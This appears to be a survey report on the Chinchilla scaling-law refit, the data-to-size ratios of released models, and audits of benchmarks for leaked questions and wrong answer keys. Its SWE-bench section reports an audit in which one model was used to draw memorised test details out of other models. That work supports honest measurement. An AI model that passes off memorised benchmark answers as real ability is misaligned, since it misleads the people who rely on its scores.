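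The early stop also explains a suspiciously narrow margin of error. The 2022 paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Researchers get such an interval by drawing many random samples from their own data, refitting each one and seeing how much the answer varies. If the search barely moves from its starting point, every sample gives nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the 2022 interval would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs as their 240, which is 600,000. (Their paper prints the multiplier as 2,116, the square of the unrounded ratio of 46. That would make it about 508,000.)

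### Both fits at Chinchilla's budget

For 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute, the refitted constants give an optimal model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The parameter count is the product of two factors. The first is αA/(βB), which is 167.6/762.9 or 0.22, raised to the power 1/0.7136, giving 0.12. The second is C/6, which is 9.8 × 10²², raised to the power 0.5126, giving 6.1 × 10¹¹. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the factors are 1.30 and 3.13 × 10¹⁰, which give 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter.

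Besiroglu and colleagues write that the 2022 constants imply "approximately 70" tokens per parameter, without naming a compute budget. Under those constants the ratio rises with compute, as C^0.087, because α is larger than β. It is 59 at Chinchilla's budget and reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly seven times as much compute. Rounding in the printed constants does not explain the 70 either, since they give 93 at Chinchilla's budget.

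The conflict was already visible in the 2022 paper, which projected a best size of 40 billion parameters from this fit but described a 70-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula favoured smaller models than their other methods did, and put this down to the slight bend in their results at larger scales, combined with the Huber loss, which treated low-compute runs as outliers. The correction appeared about 25 months after the paper.

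The mistake would have hurt a developer's results less than the gap in model size suggests. By the refitted constants, a 41-billion-parameter model ends up only 0.003 nats above the best loss at this budget, and 13% more compute would make up the difference. The estimate of the lowest achievable loss matters more to anyone forecasting progress. The unrounded 2022 constants put Chinchilla 0.23 nats above that loss and the refitted ones put it 0.16 above, so the refit leaves about a third less room for improvement.

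### An error in the replication

Within two weeks, the blogger Derek Jones (2024) had found a mistake in the replication. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, he read the same data points directly from the original file. His compute values matched the replication's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%.

His own error caused part of the discrepancy. He had taken a dashed line on the chart to mark 40 billion parameters, but Besiroglu told him that it was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and a neighbouring chart confirmed 39.55 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues had also made an error in the replication. Because the size axis has no tick marks, they had located each label's centre by estimating half the height of its characters. The resulting positions did not fit a logarithmic axis, on which the distances between the labels for 10, 40 and 100 billion must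 keep a fixed ratio.

With the sizes corrected, Jones got an α of 0.33 instead of 0.35, while β stayed at 0.37 and E moved from 1.82 to 1.80, all within about one standard error. The data determine the constant A much more loosely. It rose from 514 to 549 in a single refit but fell from 482 to 370 in a fit based on repeated samples. The version of the replication dated 16 May 2024 still has the April constants, so the set that other researchers treat as corrected is still affected by the misplaced labels.

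In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared the sizes that the 2022 paper lists for 50 models with the sizes they calculated from the models' listed dimensions using the standard formula. None matched, and the gap averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. When they refitted the reconstructed data with three versions of the sizes, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time, so errors of this size probably do little harm. Adding the same number of parameters to every model had a larger effect, with α rising from 0.20 to 0.48 as the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million. Leaving out the embedding distorts the count in much the same way, which fits Pearce and Song's account of the 2020 exponent.

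### Bias in the parabola method

Many developers avoid the five-constant fit and use the other 2022 method, which draws a line through the lowest points of parabolas. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users and shows that the method produces errors even on perfect data.

The loss curve at a fixed compute budget is not a parabola. Its steepness depends mostly on α on the small-model side and mostly on β on the large-model side. Unless α and β are equal, the curve is asymmetrical and the fitted parabola's minimum is off by the same factor at every budget. The resulting line then has the right exponent but is too high or too low.

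Czech and colleagues measured the error on artificial, noise-free data generated from the exponents published in 2022. When they extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated best number of tokens was 0.3% too low if the trial models ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low if they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. When one exponent was three times the other, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%. Chinchilla's actual bias from this source is probably smaller, because the refitted α and β are much closer together than the published 0.34 and 0.28.

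Poorly placed trial runs cause another error, because researchers have to guess the best size before finding it. If every guess is off by the same factor, only the level of the line is wrong, but if that factor drifts as the budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. In the worst simulated combination of drift and unequal exponents, the predicted number of tokens was off by 35%.

To see what this might cost in practice, they took the data points from Meta's published chart for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Their parabola fit gave an exponent of 0.5368 for text, which rounds to Meta's published 0.537, so they probably read the chart accurately. But the parabolas put the best number of tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the three-term formula did, which would make the model too small. A model with the best split of compute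 between parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute. They value the difference at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

The dollar figure looks low. It implies that the whole run would cost about $21 million. At their price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, each chip would then have to deliver about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, which is roughly its full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. They say they assumed half that speed, which would put the waste at about $2.8 million.

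Most of the 6.5% seems to come from the placement of Meta's runs. A simulation with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents and a deliberate drift in trial sizes produced only 0.2% waste. Once Czech and colleagues removed runs that were far off-centre and valleys too shallow to locate a minimum, the two methods agreed. The same filters on the rebuilt Chinchilla data cut the apparent waste at Chinchilla's own budget from 37.9% to 12.5%. These percentages measure the difference between two fits, and they equal real waste only if the three-term formula is correct, as Czech and colleagues assume.

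### Who used the faulty constants

The 2022 constants spread widely before anyone refitted them. Epoch AI's announcement of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists several works that relied on them. Sardana and colleagues used the constants to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, and Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh a model's carbon footprint against its loss. Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. A popular blog post by nostalgebraist, "chinchilla's wild implications", used them to argue that developers might run out of text. Epoch AI's own researchers had used them at least three times, once in an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

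Researchers have taken different approaches since the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the replication's code and data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also used the 245 reconstructed points. It mainly tests a formula with fixed exponents, but when the exponents were fitted freely, the data exponent was 0.34, closer to the refitted 0.366 than to the original 0.285. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) mentions that the exact constants are disputed and keeps only the form of the equation, fitting its own constants.

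Czech and colleagues refit the rebuilt data in an appendix, but they simulate Chinchilla runs with the exponents printed in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the October 2026 survey, presents constants from a fit to more than 400 models. That description matches the 2022 fit, not the refit to 240 points, so the 2022 constants still appear to be in circulation 30 months after their correction.

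### What a refit can settle

A refit takes few resources and can show that a published curve does not match its own data. The Chinchilla refit was possible partly by luck, because the chart was a vector file and the unrounded constants were still in the typesetting source. Most scaling studies give outsiders less to work with. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 do not describe how they fitted their curves, and most do not report testing the law in any meaningful way. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the search for the best-fitting constants stopped early.

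Li and colleagues also refitted the rebuilt Chinchilla data, varying one choice at a time. Starting the search from the 2022 constants gave almost exactly the 2022 fit, even though searching from the full grid of starting points found a better one. Anyone who had checked the 2022 constants by starting from them would have concluded that they were fine. When Li and colleagues fitted the 2020 paper's formula instead, they kept getting the absurd result that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

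The choice of data can change the result as much as the fitting can. Putting the five outlying runs back raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues used the 217 rebuilt points below 10²¹ FLOPs and got an exponent for model size of 0.56 to 0.57, depending on how they scored the errors, compared with 0.51 in the replication. Li and colleagues found that fitting runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 at large budgets, while fitting runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. The individual constants are even less reliable. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* fitted the three-term formula to two sets of runs on the same Wikipedia text. A was 4.26 million when model size and the amount of text had increased together, and 239 when they had varied separately.

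Even with the data and the formula fixed, very different curves can fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard search on four published datasets, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data. They looked for the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves that matched the data at least as well as the search's result. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each dataset, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of that range comes from poor searching, because the standard results scored between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit. But on artificial data, two curves that both scored within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold. For the Chinchilla data, Besiroglu and colleagues report that, at 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, their refit is consistent with anything from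 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The formula itself may also be wrong, and refitting its constants cannot reveal that unless someone tries a different formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raise the sum of the model-size and data terms to a further fitted power, so that the effects of limited model size and limited data can interact. On runs from an earlier study, Farseer, this cut the error for models larger than those in the fit from 1.48 to 0.47, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 at the farthest extrapolation. When they fitted both formulas to a more limited, L-shaped selection of the runs, the error at that distance was 9.82 with the original formula and 1.57 with theirs.

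## Records of released models and the ratio developers chose

Developers have to choose a model's size and amount of training text before a large run starts, so the specifications of finished models show which split they chose, whatever the scaling papers recommended. The last column of the table gives the size that a rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give for the same training compute, √(N × D ÷ 20).

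| Date | Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |
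| Feb 2023 | LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 68 billion |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 18 billion |
| Apr 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 77 billion |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 562 billion |

### The 300-billion-token habit

The three models that came before Chinchilla differed greatly in size but were trained on almost the same amount of text. OpenAI began the pattern with its eight GPT-3 models, which had 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues also trained all six Gopher models on 300 billion tokens (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model therefore got 23 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio of about 20 that the Chinchilla paper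 proposed two years later.

Hoffmann and colleagues link this habit to the 2020 advice and to GPT-3's example. Yet developers built smaller models than the 2020 rule recommended. On the reading that halves the compute, the rule gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute budget, 440 billion for Gopher's and 640 billion for that of Megatron-Turing, a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The actual models were 57%, 64% and 82% of those sizes, so developers were still moving towards the old rule two months before it was corrected.

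### Eleven months to the first followers

The largest LLaMA, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta described in *LLaMA*, is the first model in the table from outside DeepMind with about 20 tokens per parameter. It appeared 11 months after Chinchilla. Another developer may have published a similar model sooner, so 11 months is an upper limit on how long the first followers took. Google's PaLM, published in 2022 like Chinchilla, did not have this ratio. With 540 billion parameters, it would have needed 10.8 trillion tokens, more than four times the text that DeepMind had collected for Gopher.

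Training runs already under way explain only part of the delay. Meta's 65-billion-parameter model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips, so a developer could in principle have started again within weeks.

Text was probably the tighter constraint. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report a collection of 339 billion tokens in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. The 85-billion-parameter model that the new rule favoured would have needed 1.7 trillion. DeepMind had more text available, since it had used only 12.8% of its collection to train Gopher. Meta had to assemble 1.4 trillion tokens from public sources, and trained on its books and Wikipedia articles more than twice.

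### Why developers went past 20

The LLaMA paper adopted the new rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, but its smaller models were trained on far more tokens than the rule recommends. Touvron and colleagues note that the rule would give a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens, but that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. They wanted the model that needed the least compute to run at a given quality, even if it took more to train. Meta then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 per parameter. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, more than Chinchilla, which is nearly nine times its size.

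Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle put this reasoning into a formula in 2023, and the published version is by Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. Running a model takes only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token. If users will send and receive D_inf tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

They fix the loss and minimise this total, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and minimised the loss. The best model is always smaller than the compute-optimal one. The curve is flat at the compute-optimal point, so making the model slightly smaller and training it on more text to recover the lost quality takes almost no additional training compute, but it saves compute on every token served. How much smaller the model should be depends on D_inf. No closed formula gives the best size, so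 they find it numerically.

In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text reaches the same loss and uses 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOPs, a 17% reduction in the total. The example uses the 2022 constants, which were later corrected, so the table shows the results with both sets. Compute is in units of 10²² FLOPs.

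| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unrounded | 13 billion | 620 billion | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 2022, unrounded | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Refit | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Refit | 7 billion | 580 billion | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The corrected constants raise the saving to about 28%, which strengthens the case for small models. Extra text lowers the loss faster under the refit, so the smaller model needs less of it to catch up.

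The case for training a smaller model on more text is weaker when use is light or the model is large. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and serve 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend 6 billion parameters and only 18% more text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, which saves 28%.

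Counting FLOPs also understates the cost of serving. A model generates its output one token at a time, and the chips spend most of this time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their top speed in training but only 1% when generating output. They estimate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more FLOPs than the best alternative but costs 36% more.

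All this assumes that the loss keeps falling as the ratio rises, and Hoffmann and colleagues had trained few models above 100 tokens per parameter. An earlier analysis by Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's loss, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and the smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger models were trained on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter and showed no plateau either.

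The gains shrank faster than the formula predicts. Fitting the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter put the lowest achievable loss at 0.17 nats, while fitting it to every run gave 1.45. A formula fitted only to the usual range of ratios therefore overestimates the benefit of very long training, and the savings in the table are probably somewhat too high for the same reason. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also found that a scaling law for heavily trained models has to be fitted to data that includes them.

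### Models that try many times

Reasoning models use more running compute because they write long working before answering or make several attempts. Longer working adds to D_inf. Repeated attempts need a different calculation because they also change the chance of success. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set one budget for training and another for answering, and let the developer choose the model size, the training text and the number of attempts, k.

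If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a compute budget for answering equal to one pass through Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten attempts. If each has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need to be right 65% of the time on its single attempt to match it. This simple calculation overstates the small model's chances because it will fail some questions on every attempt, so Roberts and colleagues also fit how difficulty varies between questions.

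They fitted their laws to 106 saved models, a set that extends the one Porian and colleagues had trained. According to the fits, the best models are much smaller and trained much longer than the 2022 rule suggests. New models trained in the recommended range beat the compute-optimal ones at equal answering budgets. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the long-trained models were harder to fine-tune. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters and the test questions were easy, while the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only if something, such as a test suite for code, can identify the right attempt.

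### A narrow question and a moving answer

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, so a ratio of 1,900 does not show that they were wrong. Their calculation left out the cost of running the model, though they mentioned lower running costs as a benefit of Chinchilla's smaller size. Many developers wanted a model of a given quality at the lowest total cost of training and running it, and no single ratio is best for that.

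Llama 3 405B is a better test, since Meta chose its size to suit the training budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes trial runs at 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and a scaling law fitted to them. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The ratio rises slowly with compute under this law, and at Chinchilla's budget it is about 30. Meta's data and recipe therefore account for roughly half of the difference between 41 and Chinchilla's 20, and the larger budget accounts for the rest.

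Czech and colleagues refitted Meta's trial runs and found that the parabola method had put the best number of tokens about 60% too high. At a fixed compute budget, fewer tokens means a larger model, so the same runs support a ratio of either 41 or about 16 tokens per parameter, depending on the fitting method. Meta may therefore have trained its flagship past the optimum without meaning to. The effect on performance was small in either case, because the loss curves flatten near their lowest point as compute budgets grow. Meta gave this as its reason for not worrying about the model's exact size.

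### Two ways to count a mixture-of-experts model

Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its compute depends on the active count, but the memory needed to hold it depends on the total. For any given amount of text, the number of tokens per parameter is 3.6 times higher if only active parameters are counted.

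The gap between total and active parameter counts has widened in newer models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an open model with 31.75 billion parameters that uses six of the 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer per token. Its active count is 3.31 billion without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it. The choice of whether to count the embedding had also distorted the 2020 exponent. Twenty tokens per parameter would mean 66 billion tokens by the smallest count and 635 billion by the largest.

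Two sets of research models from 2026 are documented in enough detail to calculate both ratios. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) compares small models trained on Greek and English, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models trained repeatedly on the same text.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
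|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Mixer Matter?*, 16 experts | 122 million | 419 million | 25 | 7 |
| *Does the Mixer Matter?*, 32 experts | 122 million | 759 million | 25 | 4 |
| *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, largest | 998 million | 8.5 billion | 20 | 2.4 |

*Does the Mixer Matter?* calls the extra capacity of its expert models "heavily undertrained", which is true only by the total parameter count. The models were trained on slightly more than 20 tokens per active parameter. The 2022 experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues don't show which count is right, because they used dense models, in which the two are equal. The active count fits the compute formula, but given the results in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, 20 is probably too low by that count as well.

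### Twenty as a habit

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still widely used as a reference point. *Does the Mixer Matter?* compares its own models with a compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20, and Roberts and colleagues describe the figure as a rule of thumb among practitioners. The training budgets in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* are exactly 20 times the nominal active size: 1.6 billion tokens for 80 million parameters, 4 billion for 200 million and 20 billion for 1 billion. The choice is reasonable for experiments like these, since nobody will serve the models to millions of users and training is the main cost. It is a poor target for a commercial product, and Meta's flagship models kept to it for about one generation.

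### What specifications leave out

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokeniser. Meta changed its tokeniser for Llama 3, which raised the average length of a token in a sample of English text from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. Counted in Llama 2's tokens, Llama 3 405B's training data would come to about 48 tokens per parameter instead of 39.

The ratio also does not show why a developer chose it. The smallest GPT-3 model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter because OpenAI gave every model the same text, while Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 because Meta wanted it to be cheap to run. These reasons are found only in the accompanying papers, and the developers who publish such papers are not typical. Meta released its weights for other people to run, often on a single chip, so it had an unusually strong reason to train small models for a long time.

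The leading closed developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, do not publish parameter or token counts for their current models, so outsiders infer the ratio from prices, chips and compute. In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, revised two such estimates in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He halved his guess at the best ratio for a typical mixture-of-experts model, from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60, and lowered his guess at the number of active parameters in Claude Opus 4.x from 650 billion to 450 billion.

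## Benchmark audits for leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Most people judge a model by its benchmark scores and never see its loss. A score measures ability only if the model has not seen the questions and the answer key is right. Audits have found leaked questions and wrong answer keys in some of the most widely quoted benchmarks. Leaks raise scores, while key errors usually lower them because the grader marks correct answers wrong.

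### How auditors look for leaked questions

The simplest method for finding leaked questions is string matching. A program cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and searches the training text for the same runs. Developers often do this before training and delete the matches, but the search misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions.

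To find reworded copies, auditors use a program that converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They then inspect the training passages closest to each test question. The similarity cut-off is hard to choose. School arithmetic problems, for example, all resemble one another, so a loose cut-off flags many problems that aren't copies, and a strict one misses copies with new names and numbers.

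Both searches need the training text, which the leading developers keep private, but memory tests need only the model. An auditor can give the model part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest word for word. An auditor can also measure the model's loss on the exact wording, per character instead of per token. An unusually low loss means that the model assigns the wording a high probability, which suggests that the text was in its training data. A newer detector, CoDeC, compares the model's confidence in a question with and without other questions from the same benchmark placed before it. These examples normally help with unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt recall of memorised text, so a fall in confidence is a sign of memorisation. Angulo and colleagues point out that no memory test can rule out leaks in a closed model, because failing to extract a question does not prove that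 it was absent from the training data.

The last method doesn't require access to the training data. Researchers write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new set suggests that the old score was too high.

Using new, private questions blocks only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues list. A private medical test may draw on published case reports that the model was trained on. A forecasting question may concern an event that happened before the model's training ended. New word problems may follow a template so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning. A model with tools may also find the answer during the test, for example in a code project's saved history. Auditors have to check each run for this, because the same benchmark can be safe in one set-up and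 compromised in another.

### GSM8K under different methods

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By April 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a matched test, GSM1k, to measure how much of that performance reflected real ability.

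Scale AI, a data company, recruited the writers. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check, and the team kept the 1,250 that best matched GSM8K in the size of their answers.

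People found GSM1k no harder than GSM8K. Fourteen crowdworkers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems. Others tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Two older models whose training text predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later version. Even the models with large drops could still do arithmetic. In the first version, Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but solved over 68% of the new problems.

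Leaks explain only part of this. Models that assigned GSM8K's wording a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, an open mathematics model, assigned the wording a very high probability and showed almost no drop. Its developers found very few GSM8K problems in the training text they had published. Another model had a large drop although it assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's solutions indirectly, through training that rewarded correct reasoning steps. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

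The leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company would be unlikely to filter the data more carefully for its largest model alone.

*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that imperfect matching between the tests would explain a gap in scores just as well as memorisation would. The human trials weaken this objection, since people found GSM1k slightly easier, but a problem that is easy for people can still be hard for a model.

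Newer models have shown the gap too. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that SDAR-Chat, a family of chat models, scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K and 2–7% lower on GSM1k. The tests have about 1,300 and 1,250 questions, so at scores near 88%, chance alone can separate the two results by about 2.5 points, and the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The finding of contamination also favored the researchers' own models, which SDAR-Chat had sometimes beaten on GSM8K.

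The memory tests give much larger figures. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ran CoDeC on four small models, and it flagged between 21.2% (Gemma-2-2B) and 78.1% (Falcon3-3B-Instruct) of GSM8K problems. It flagged none in a version of GSM8K with redefined operators. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised the original text, which is probably too strong. A redefined operator is unfamiliar to any model, so worked examples would help whether or not the original had leaked.

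Using its own scoring method, *DCR* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination risk of 36.1% on GSM8K and adjusts its accuracy down to 38.0%. If the deduction is proportional to the risk, the original accuracy was about 59% and the deduction is about 21 points, more than twice the largest drop in the later version of the GSM1k study.

| Method | Models | Result for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Search of published training text | Llemma | very few leaked problems |
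| CoDeC | Gemma-2-2B | 21.2% of problems flagged |
| CoDeC | Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 78.1% of problems flagged |
| DCR | Qwen2.5-7B | risk score of 36.1% |
| GSM1k | leading models of 2024 | little or no drop |
| GSM1k | worst model of 2024 | 8 points lower |
| GSM1k | SDAR-Chat, 2026 | 2–7% lower |

These results cover different models. CoDeC estimates how many questions a model has memorised, while GSM1k estimates how much memorisation affects its score. A model can have seen most of a test without scoring any higher, if it would have solved the problems anyway.

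### Wrong labels in older tests

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. For each item, a model that had not trained on that item predicted the label. An algorithm then estimated how often each class had been mislabeled as each other class, and flagged the items where the model disagreed most confidently with the given label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its given label.

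On average, 51% of the items the algorithm flagged were errors, which puts the error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the items it didn't flag. Rates ran from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. Researchers had used ImageNet's photographs and labels to rank image models since 2012, nine years before the audit. Workers rejected 2,916 of its 50,000 labels, or 5.8%, but a majority of workers agreed on the algorithm's suggested replacement for only 1,428. The other images showed two objects, fit neither label, or divided the workers. ImageNet's error rate is therefore about 6% if every rejected label counts as an error, or 3% if only those with an agreed replacement do.

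Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set. But it showed that larger models reproduced the wrong labels on mislabelled images more often than smaller models did, because they had learned the labellers' habits better. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

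In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, contain an error. Chinchilla's lead was only slightly larger, at 7.6 points, but the comparison probably stands because both models faced the same faulty questions.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem pairs a reported issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that resolved it. The model sees the report and the code before the fix, then writes its own change. It passes if hidden tests that used to fail now succeed and other tests still do. Some of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely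 quoted scores on the new test, and OpenAI used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its safety decisions.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. It had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults that made them very hard or impossible to solve.

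In 49 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One of these problems requires a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a number-theory function, but the original developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

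The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. If all of them were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so flaws in the test may partly explain the recent slowdown.

Leaks, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of the Django web framework that introduced the parameter.

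OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, adjusting its approach between turns. A judge model graded how much specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a description and its fix from the problem's identifier alone.

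OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems had leaked, and it published no corrected scores. The audit therefore shows that all three models were trained on some of the test, but not how much this raised their scores or whether correcting for it would change their ranking.

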